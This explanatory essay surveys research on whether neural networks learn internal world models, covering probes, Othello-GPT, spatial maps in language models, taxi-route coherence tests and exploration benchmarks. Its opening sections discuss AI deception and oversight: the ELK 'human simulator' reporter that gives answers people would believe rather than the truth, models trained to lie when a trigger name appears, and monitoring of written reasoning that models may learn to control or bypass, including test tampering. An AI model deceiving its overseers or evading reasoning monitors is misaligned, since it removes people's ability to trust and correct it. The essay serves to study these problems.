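*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), an Alignment Research Center report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, centres on that drawback. It describes an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions, and a planner looks for actions after which the diamond still appears to be there. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and leave a convincing picture in front of the lens. The predictor may well represent whether the diamond is still there, since it has to work out how the image is produced, but its predicted video looks the same in both cases.

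One remedy is to train a *reporter*, a second network that receives the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can supply correct answers for training in simple cases where they know what happened. But two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in those cases. A *direct translator* answers from what the predictor's internal state represents about the diamond, while a *human simulator* gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. They disagree only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contains no correct answers for those cases.

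Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to favour the translator, such as penalising reporters that are complicated or slow, but for each one they could describe a situation in which it would fail. For instance, if the predictor's concepts are very different from ours, translating them might be more complicated than imitating a person. They were looking for a method that would work in the worst case, so these examples do not show that the simple methods fail in practice.

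Wentworth has argued in other work that capable models tend to use the same concepts as people, which would make the problem easier. Rosas and colleagues' proof that perfect predictors with the same interface share a single smallest model slightly supports this, but people and neural networks have different senses and are far from perfect predictors. Even if they shared a model, we would not know how the network encodes it.

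Experiments give more direct grounds for optimism. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then trained simple predictors to read the correct answer from the models' internal activity. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used in training. Checking for unusual internal activity, without translating it, was also a good way to flag the false answers. The experiments used only facts that people could state and check, so they don't cover a model with unfamiliar concepts.

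Companies can also read the reasoning that current language models write before they answer, but both sides in the perplexity dispute expect this to become less informative. Pachocki wants companies to stop at a limit until they reach a milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning. According to IT之家, Kaplan accepts that models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. He still thinks companies can detect specific kinds of misbehaviour, such as tampering with a test, if they make their monitoring models more capable as the models they monitor improve. The vault is a harder case, because a monitor that relies on the same camera would also see the diamond in its place.

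## Reading the environment from a network's internal activity

Researchers already use *probes* to look for implicit models in trained networks. A probe is a small predictor trained to infer some property of the environment from a network's internal activity. It is a much simpler version of the reporter that Christiano and colleagues imagined.

### Probing and intervention

Suppose a neural network controls a door robot that has no door sensor, and we want to know whether the network keeps track of the door. The network's internal activity at each step is a list of numbers, z₁, z₂ and so on. We record these numbers over many runs, along with the door's true position, and look for weights that make

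score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

positive when the door is open and negative when it is closed. This is a *linear* probe. A *nonlinear* probe is a small neural network, which can combine the numbers in more complicated ways. We then test the probe on runs that we left out of its training.

A probe's accuracy means little by itself. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing it with two other figures. The *floor* is the accuracy that simple facts about the network's input already allow, and the *ceiling* is the best that anyone could do with the whole input. Suppose we can guess the door's position 85% of the time from the robot's last action, and 95% of the time from its whole history. A probe that is right 90% of the time then recovers

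(0.90 − 0.85)/(0.95 − 0.85) = 0.5

or half of what the network could have worked out beyond the obvious. Another common control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights.

A network's activity can carry information about the door without representing it, and the network might not use that information at all. Researchers therefore also *intervene* on the activity. While the door is closed, they add a multiple of the probe's weights to the activity, z′ = z + αw, so that the probe's answer changes to "open". If the robot now moves instead of pushing, its choice depends on the part of the activity that they changed.

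### A network trained on Othello moves

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but finding each disc's current colour requires tracking every change.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to continue lists of Othello moves. They gave the network, Othello-GPT, 20 million games of random legal moves, written as sequences of squares, without the rules or a board. The trained network's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memory of particular games can't explain this. When the researchers chose one of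 the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on test games rose only to 0.02%.

"Emergent World Representations" describes probes trained to classify each square of an Othello board as black, white or empty from the internal activity of a network trained to predict moves. At the best layer, nonlinear probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% on the same kind of network with random weights. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares on the trained network.

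To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, the researchers edited its internal activity until the probe gave a different answer for one square. They then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, they counted an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well in positions that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. The network could not have learned suitable replies to those positions from its training games.

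In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict each disc's colour. If we instead label each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), a linear probe classifies about 99.6% of squares correctly. Suppose one number in the network is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". To get the disc's colour, we have to multiply that number by +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, and a weighted sum can't do this. With the new labels, the researchers could edit the network's internal board just by adding a vector at each layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

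Nanda and colleagues also found that Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. They suggested that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. But editing the internal board still changed the predicted moves correctly in late positions, so the network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

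Later work has mostly strengthened the original claim. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven families of language model on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and used a different method to test whether they had learned the layout of the board. It concluded that the results were more direct evidence for the hypothesis than the original probes. Garg calculated a baseline using only which player placed each disc, ignoring all later changes of colour. When the labels are black, white and empty, this baseline is correct for 80% of squares, compared with 74% for the old linear probe. With "mine" and "yours", the baseline is 81% and the linear probe reaches 99%, so the network's activity must reflect the changes of colour as well as the list of moves.

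Researchers have also looked for the rules of the game in the network's activity. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a method for finding individual neurons that respond to particular patterns on the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, trained linear probes that separate legal moves from illegal ones. The probes also identify whether an illegal move used an occupied square, failed to trap any discs or would have been legal only for the other player. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the network uses these distinctions. They did measure the total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, which is a stricter test than checking only its top-ranked move. This total is low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% at move 58.

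### Places and dates in language models

Nobody has a complete list of rules for the world that language models learn about, but researchers can test whether a model's internal activity encodes known facts about it, such as the locations of cities. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave the names of 39,585 places to Meta's Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activity at the end of its name. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. On places not used to train the probes, R² was 0.91 for the largest model and 0.88 for the smallest. For the death years of 37,539 historical figures, it was 0.84 and 0.79. Nonlinear probes did little better.

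Gurnee and Tegmark raised the most important objection themselves. If a model encoded only which country each place is in, a probe could still learn from its training examples where each country is, then put every French town in the middle of France. The map would then be in the probe rather than the language model. To test for this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training examples. Their measure of error, which is 0.5 for random guesses, rose from 0.07 to 0.16 for the largest model. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the model has its own map, in coordinates that the probe must learn to convert.

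Some individual neurons also respond to location or date. Fixing the value of one "time neuron" changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book appeared, so the model does use some of this information.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the probing with static word vectors. These are fixed lists of numbers, one for each word, that summarise which other words tend to appear near it. Each place was represented by the average of the vectors for the words in its name, without a network processing the name. Probes on these averages predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between places that share a name, reached 0.79. The smallest Llama-2 model reached about 0.90 on the same places.

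The Llama-2 probe's lead is weaker evidence of a map than it looks. Guessing that each place lies at the average position of places in its country would achieve an R² of 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the truth was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than always guessing the average location.

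Yet the model does encode more than a list of countries. Barenholtz removed from its activity everything that a place's country could predict, then trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe's ordering of places within a country had a correlation of more than 0.5 with the true order. The original probe's median error was 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors. Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding can't establish that language models have internal models of the world, but does not conclude that they lack them.

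Garg's results support the same conclusion. Fragments of two to four letters from a place's name are enough to predict its position on the world map with an R² of 0.61, presumably because names in the same region look alike. For the world and the United States, probes of Llama-2's internal activity closed between 63% and 77% of the gap between the letter-fragment score and a perfect score. For New York City, the letter fragments scored 0.33 and the probes scored between 0.22 and 0.36, which is no evidence that Llama-2 has an internal street map.

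*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation for these maps. It proves that patterns of word co-occurrence produce characteristic shapes in word vectors. Cyclic time forms a circle, historical time a curved line, and geography a curved sheet. Larger models contain similar shapes. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) looks for such curves in Llama-2, using a probe that fits flexible functions of date and position rather than assuming linear ones.

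The maps can be accurate even if they come from word statistics. Texts about neighbouring places share vocabulary because the places share a climate, a language and institutions, so the statistics have some of the "relation-structure" that Craik required of a model. But because much of the map is already in the text, finding it in a language model with a probe does not show that the model did anything sophisticated to get it.

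### The shape of belief states

A stronger test is to calculate in advance what the network's activity should look like. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) does this for networks trained on the output of simple random processes. An ideal predictor of such a process keeps a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states that produce the output.

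One illustration is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit forever. If we start watching at an unknown point and see "01", the random digit must come next. If we see "10" instead, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next digit has an even chance of being 0. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a one in four chance in the second. The two beliefs about where we are in the cycle therefore differ, even though they give the same prediction for the next digit.

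With three hidden states, we can draw every belief as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty that the process is in one state. For another three-state process, the points an ideal predictor can reach form a *fractal*, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next symbol of this process and looked for a linear map from the 64 numbers in its final layer to the triangle. The mapped activity reproduced the fractal.

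A linear map with enough free parameters might produce a striking pattern by chance, so the experiment included several controls. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the map was fitted to 20% of the data and used to plot the other 80%. Shuffling the beliefs, so that each input was paired with the wrong one, made the mapped points collapse into the centre of the triangle.

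The researchers then used a process in which two random digits come before a third that depends on whether they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-digit predictions accounted for only 31%. The network therefore preserved distinctions that mattered only for later digits, although it was trained only to predict the next one. These distinctions appeared when the researchers combined all the layers, but not in the final layer, where the network needs only its next-digit prediction.

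A network whose activity tracks the right beliefs must contain some estimate of how the hidden states follow one another, as must a door robot that keeps a belief state. This estimate is closer to a transition function than a map of cities is, although these processes have no actions.

The match isn't always perfect. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) argues that the way transformers combine information from earlier symbols forces them to use a modified version of the ideal update, and explains the resulting shapes. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to agents that interact with one another.

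*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that large language models also encode belief states linearly when they read the output of such processes, and that editing the encoded beliefs changes their predictions. According to the paper, the edits are hard to interpret because the probability of the next symbol is a weighted sum of the beliefs, so an edit may work by changing the immediate prediction without the model using the rest of the belief. The processes were chosen partly because they are fairly predictable, so the result may not hold for others.

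### Plans in a Sokoban-playing agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied the model-free Sokoban player from the earlier discussion of explicit models. Unlike Othello-GPT and the language models, which make predictions, this agent chooses actions. Its puzzles have four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid.

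Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent that plans would represent, for each square, the direction in which it will next push a box off that square, if it ever does. They also examined the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. Linear probes predicted both far better from the agent's activity than from the board. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, its encoded plans became steadily more accurate.

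The interventions used levels with a short route and a long one. Each intervention added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. At the network's last layer, this made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of trials and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of trials, respectively. The box interventions were less reliable at the first layer, where they worked 56.2% of the time.

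A plan is a prediction of the agent's own behaviour, and an agent might form one without representing what each action does. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that in a similar Sokoban network, the weights that extend a plan from one square to the next encode the change of position that each action causes. The paper describes this as part of a learned transition model. The network extends plans forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps.

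The Sokoban agents were trained without an explicit world model, yet they learned at least some of the information one would contain. This supports Richens and colleagues' view that capable agents acquire such information. The results also show that a network uses the information, which their theorem doesn't prove.

### Objections and replies

A probe may compute the information that we credit to the network, like the function that decrypted the door robot's photograph. In Othello, a probe could recover the moves from the network's activity and work out the board itself. But nonlinear probes did poorly on a random network, which also preserves much of its input, and this suggests that they weren't working out the board themselves. Small probes reduce the risk further. The ones Bush and colleagues relied on had 160 adjustable numbers each and received the activity for only one square, so they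 could hardly have solved a Sokoban level.

A probe can score well because the answer is almost explicit in the input. Garg's floor, the accuracy of a simple classifier given only the text, is a control for this. Earlier researchers had trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social class from a language model's activity with 94% to 98% accuracy, but a classifier that counted words and phrases in the conversation reached 92% to 98%. The same control can also support the claim that a probe detects more than wording. Probes trained on true and false comparisons of numbers judged Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy, while a classifier based on the wording did no better than chance.

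Researchers intervene because a network may not use the information its activity contains. An intervention can also mislead, because an edit may change more than the intended property or push the activity into a state that never occurs naturally. Bush and colleagues' random vectors are a good control for this. If any disturbance of that size had made the agent take the longer route, the random vectors would have done so too.

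Richens and colleagues object that intervention tests presuppose a causal model. In the Othello experiments, for example, to say which moves *should* follow an edit, the researchers had to assume that the moves so far determine an internal board, which in turn determines the next move. They took the details from the rules of the game. Nobody has comparable rules for how a city's latitude should affect the next word of a text, so it is much harder to design an edit that decisively tests a map in a language model.

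But presupposing a causal model to test it isn't circular, because the test can still fail. Othello-GPT could have kept predicting the old legal moves after the edit, and the hypothesis would have failed. Passing the test, however, doesn't rule out other causal models that imply the same results. Richens and colleagues' procedure avoids this problem by using only an agent's choices, but it needs an agent that accepts a wide range of goals and reliably achieves them.

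A third objection is that researchers find only what they look for. The first Othello team looked for colours and wrongly concluded that the board had no simple linear form. One alternative is a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites a network's activity as a combination of a few features at a time, without any labels. It can miss a great deal: Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 report in which its features matched only nine of 180 board features. Their own label-free method looks for illegal moves by measuring how far the activity shifts from one move to the next. It ranks a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, or 75% with the best autoencoder, compared with 50% by chance. Shai and colleagues' approach seems more promising where it applies, because researchers can work out from the theory what to look for before they train a probe.

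### Criteria for a learned world model

Three researchers who have worked on Othello-GPT based the 2025 definition of a world model discussed earlier on these lessons. The table lists the conditions that Li and colleagues consider and shows how they apply to Othello-GPT, with the board as the state that the network is supposed to represent.

| Condition | Requirement | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
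| Simple | A simple function gets the state from the activity | A linear probe is right about 99.6% of squares |
| Learned | No equally simple function gets it from the input | Knowing who placed each disc gives only 81% |
| Emergent | No equally simple function gets it from the output | Legal moves reveal some empty squares, but not the owners of most discs |
| Causal | The state determines some aspect of the output | Edits to the board change which moves the network predicts |
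| Causally complete | The state determines the whole output | Doubtful, because of the shortcuts late in the game |

The evidence for the second condition is indirect, because Garg's floor uses a summary of the moves instead of testing every simple function of them. The evidence for the third comes from the nature of the game, not from an experiment. Still, Othello-GPT meets the first four conditions about as well as any network could be expected to. Li and colleagues do not require completeness, which they think is unlikely in a system like ChatGPT, and they accept that a network may combine a world model with rough shortcuts.

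Language models' maps meet the second condition less well. Li and colleagues pointed out that word statistics already contain a rough linear map, and said more work was needed to show that the models had learned one. Barenholtz's comparison has since provided some of it. By this standard, the broad arrangement of countries is mostly in the data, and only the extra precision of the models' maps might count as learned.

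The definition covers only the representation of states, so it excludes the weights that Taufeeque and colleagues found in the Sokoban network. It also allows for *local* models, which work only in some situations, and Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems have only local models. Even within one game, a model's quality can depend on the training data. When the first team trained Othello-GPT on championship games instead of random ones, nonlinear probes were wrong about at least 9.4% of squares, and the network's top-ranked move was illegal 5% of the time.

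## Testing whether a learned model is coherent

Even when a probe finds the environment's state in a network's activity, the network can make different predictions for the same state, depending on the history that led to it. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for this that uses only the network's predictions. The network should allow the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. If the histories lead to different states, its predictions should show which continuations are possible after one but not the other.

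### Three histories of a door

The test applies to deterministic environments, so suppose the door robot's pushes always work. The robot starts in room A behind a closed door. A network learns from records of the robot's actions and the room the robot is in after each one.

| History | Door afterwards | Can "move" now take the robot to room B? |
|---|---|---|
| Push, pull | Closed | No |
| Pull, pull | Closed | No |
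| Pull, push | Open | Yes |

"Push, pull" and "pull, pull" end in the same state, so a coherent network must rule out "move, and arrive in room B" after both. A network that relies on the rule that moving works after a push will wrongly allow that continuation after "push, pull", which is a failure of *compression*. A network that counts pushes and pulls but ignores their order shows a failure of *distinction*, because it treats "push, pull" and "pull, push" alike although the door is closed after the first and open after the second.

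Earlier researchers often checked only whether a network's preferred next step was legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the environment's rules if it identifies exactly which next steps are legal after every possible history. But a network that is nearly perfect at this may have learned nothing. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which the players keep dropping discs until the board is full. If the board has seven columns and 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. We have to look many moves ahead to show that the program does not track the board. The test therefore uses the shortest continuations that distinguish two states, however long they are.

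The compression score is the share of pairs of histories leading to the same state for which the network allows the same continuations. For distinction, *recall* is based on the continuations that are possible from one state but not from another. It is the share of these that the network also allows after a history leading to the first state but not after one leading to the second. A trained network gives every step at least a tiny probability, so the researchers counted a step as allowed if its probability was above 1%.

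### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides, worked out routes between them, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes, a second on routes that were shortest after they randomly changed the street lengths, and a third on random walks.

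All three networks did extremely well on the usual measures. Nearly 100% of the next turns they rated most likely were legal, and linear probes recovered the current intersection from their activity at least 91% of the time. The first network found the shortest route for 97% of trips not in its training data.

The researchers then forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one and let the network continue from there.

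| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes without detours | With 1% detours | With 10% | With 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Quanta Magazine describes the 1% condition as blocking 1% of the streets, which makes the network's drop in performance sound more surprising than it is. The condition was a 1% chance of a detour at every step, and the average shortest route in the training data was about 40 steps long, so roughly a third of trips would have included a detour. But the share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that the first network failed on nearly every trip with a detour.

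The researchers sampled 6,400 trips from the network and used an algorithm to draw the map its routes implied, adding a false street only when a route required one. The resulting map had streets running in directions that contradicted their labels, and it needed flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors can't explain this, because when the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's own, the map came out much closer to the real one.

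However, that map came from the network trained on random walks, which coped with almost every detour. A network can therefore navigate robustly even if its routes don't fit any possible city. The two fragile networks lacked its ability to tell intersections apart. The second was much larger than the first and had more than ten times as many training routes, but it was no more robust. Random walks pass through all sorts of places in many different orders, while shortest routes never include a recovery from a wrong turn.

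The same contrast appeared in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed the test and one trained on championship games failed. Language models of the time were also inconsistent. GPT-4 solved all the seating puzzles it was given, but treated equivalent sets of clues alike only 21% of the time.

### Planetary orbits

Researchers can also test what a network has learned by teaching it a new task from a few examples and seeing how it generalises. A network that has a model of its world should easily learn tasks that depend on the states in that model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried this with a transformer trained on planetary orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

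The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, the force F is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They used *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the network's answers implied for each of five samples of solar systems.

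| Sample | Formula that fitted the network's answers |
|---|---|
| Newton's law, for comparison | F ∝ m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the nearest known examples, the same search found Newton's law every time.

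The table shows only that the network's answers did not follow Newton's law and that the errors differed from sample to sample. The formulas are not good evidence that the network was using them as laws, because symbolic regression always returns some formula. Here it could combine only a few operations, so it will fit nested sines and cosines to a messy set of errors.

Another reasonable criticism of the task is that the simulated planets were too light to affect each other or the sun noticeably. The force depends on a planet's mass, but almost nothing about that mass can be inferred from its orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by supplying the correct force at two points in each system they tested. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do depend on both masses. The force law inferred from its answers was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is simpler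 but still wrong.

The same study's results for Othello were easier to interpret. A network trained to draw the board often drew the wrong one, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the right one. The network seems to have partly merged boards that allow the same next moves. This does little harm to its next-move predictions, but it breaks the rule for a homomorphism, because two such boards can allow different moves later. The network had still learned a good deal about the board. Training on Othello moves beforehand raised a transformer's accuracy at judging which colour had more discs from 75% to 96%.

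### From Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure on orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers. These lists were random at first, so those of neighbouring bins were unrelated until training made them similar. Even after 20 billion tokens of training, a linear probe recovered the bins' true positions with an R² of only 0.86, and the network represented a circular orbit as a fuzzy cloud. It could not learn a law about distance because it could not measure distance accurately.

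In smaller experiments, Liu and colleagues found that the error in this internal map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of data. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. At the full 7,000 bins, extra data eventually brought little improvement. Replacing the bins with ordinary continuous coordinates removed the problem, though the researchers also had to add noise to the training examples to stop small errors from building up.

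With these changes, the network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had. To get it to use forces, as Newton did, the researchers cut off its view of the past. Over a short time Δt, a planet's position is approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

A network given a long stretch of an orbit can fit a curve and extend it. If it is given only the last few positions, it has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. Liu and colleagues report that a network restricted to recent positions developed internal representations of force.

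This shows that an ordinary transformer can learn the right kind of model for orbits without more data. But the researchers chose the restriction because they already knew that Newton's law depends only on the present state. Their planets also all orbited suns of the same mass, so the experiment doesn't show that the network could learn how force depends on mass.

### Physics in generated video

The same question applies to how video generators model physics, although nobody chooses the variables for them. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced a test called Physics-IQ, in which a generator has to continue a video of a real experiment, such as a ball rolling into a rubber duck. The 66 experiments cover solids, fluids, heat, light and magnetism. The test compares the generated video with the real one on where, when and how much things move, and on how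 closely the pixels match. The researchers filmed each experiment twice, and the top score of 100 means that the generated video is as close to the first take as the second take is.

The best generator at the test's launch scored 29.5, according to *Physics IQ Benchmark*. The record on the original test has since risen to 62.6, held by a method that uses a separate learned world model to improve a generator's physics. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found that some of what the test measured was not physics. Of its 198 video prompts, 69 were unclear, and 59 of the recordings contained irrelevant movement. They corrected these faults and tested six generators in 2026:

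| Generator | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 25.3 |

These scores are low, but they can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. On the original scale, better prompts raised Sora 2's score from 12.7 to 25.3, largely by stopping unwanted camera movements. Six months earlier, the same product had scored 42.8 with the old prompts, so a commercial generator's score may soon be out of date.

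Physics-IQ also can't detect incoherence directly, because it compares each video with a single recording. It may penalise a plausible outcome that differs from the recorded one, and it doesn't check whether a generator follows the same law in every scene. *Principia* (2026) comes closer to checking this. It uses more than 500 real scenes, each with two objects whose movements must be related in a certain way because the same law governs both. For example, two balls dropped together from the same height should land together, however far away the camera is. A video could fail because the balls land at different times, even if each one falls convincingly.

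### Exploring first, answering afterwards

An agent with a coherent model should also be able to answer questions it did not expect. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test this, called WorldTest, and uses it to build a benchmark called AutumnBench. The agent first explores a small grid world without rewards, for as long as it chooses, and can reset the world at any time. It then does one of three tasks: choose the missing part of a partly hidden scene from six options, notice when one of the world's rules changes, or reach a target arrangement.

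AutumnBench has 43 worlds and 129 tasks. Warrier and colleagues gave the tasks to 517 people and five language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet. People did better than the models on all three kinds of task. However, the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, which is higher than a typical participant's score. The researchers used it because many of the paid participants made little effort.

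People and models also explored differently. About an eighth of people's actions were resets and another eighth were waiting to see what happened, while the two together made up less than 7% of each model's actions. In 31 of the 43 cases, Claude never reset the world. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as one would to check whether a particular action had caused a result.

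Current models are much more capable than the ones in that study. The best evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that, at its highest reasoning setting and with its hidden reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

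ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent on reaching goals, so it tests fewer kinds of question than AutumnBench, and its games involve no chance. The broader *ExplorationBench* (2026) uses worlds whose rules conflict with what the agent already knows and sets new tasks after the agent has finished exploring, so the agent can't succeed just by recalling familiar rules.

### Local rules or approximate models

These mixed results have two common explanations. One is that networks learn what Quanta Magazine calls "bags of heuristics", many local rules that work in familiar cases but don't fit together. If so, a network should fail abruptly in unfamiliar cases and give conflicting answers to equivalent questions, and more training of the same kind should add rules without making them consistent. The other is that networks learn approximate models. In that case, consistency should improve as training covers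 more situations, and what a network learns for one task should help it with others.

The first two taxi networks fit the first explanation, and the one trained on random walks mostly fits the second. All three were transformers trained to predict the next direction, so neither explanation holds for all such networks. Which one is right for a given network seems to depend on whether its training penalized confusing two states. A driver who always takes the shortest route can confuse two corners without going wrong if the route never requires him to tell them apart.

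The 2026 results don't support the idea that scale alone makes a model coherent. Training on 20 billion tokens had not been enough for the orbit network, but Liu and colleagues improved it by changing its inputs and how much of the past it could use. Video generators have improved since the first Physics-IQ scores, but the best one in the corrected test still scored only about a third of the maximum.

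The evidence for approximate models is much stronger for systems that can reason and keep notes. Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation it had devised, recorded the positions of objects, and used these notes to plan sequences of moves. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote simulators and search programs for individual games. These are explicit models, more like the one Shakey's programmers wrote than anything a probe might find in a network. So a network with patchy knowledge can still act on a coherent model if it builds one during the task.

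Memory mattered at least as much as extended reasoning. With only its notes, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much it reasoned. When it could keep its hidden reasoning state, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including with reasoning turned off.

Success in one kind of game may not carry over to others. The research group Epoch AI had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play the card game *Earthborne Rangers* up to 30 times, gave them the rulebook and encouraged them to take notes. None of them improved, and all scored far below an expert's 20 points out of 21. Those models are older than Astra, but their results show that a system that can write notes doesn't necessarily learn from them.

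### People's maps

People would fail some of these tests too. Reno, Nevada, is west of San Diego, but many people assume it is east because Nevada is east of California. Someone may know two ways to a station without realising that they cross, or fail to recognise a familiar corner when approaching it from the other side. That is a failure of compression, in the taxi study's terms. Kepler predicted the planets' positions very precisely without a law of force, so he would also have failed the orbit test.

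The comparison with drivers is also a little unfair to the taxi networks, because they received only their start, their destination and the turns so far. A driver with an inconsistent map of Manhattan can read the street signs after a wrong turn, using the world as its own model, as Brooks advised. The inconsistency matters only when there are no signs to read or when someone has to plan a whole route in advance.

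People also revise their maps when they notice a contradiction, but the models in Warrier and colleagues' study often did not. In the tasks with hidden scenes, they sometimes recognised that what they saw conflicted with the rules they had worked out earlier, but still answered by those rules. Astra did better in one of the ARC games, a maze with moving guards, where it wrote a program to compare its model's predictions with what it observed.
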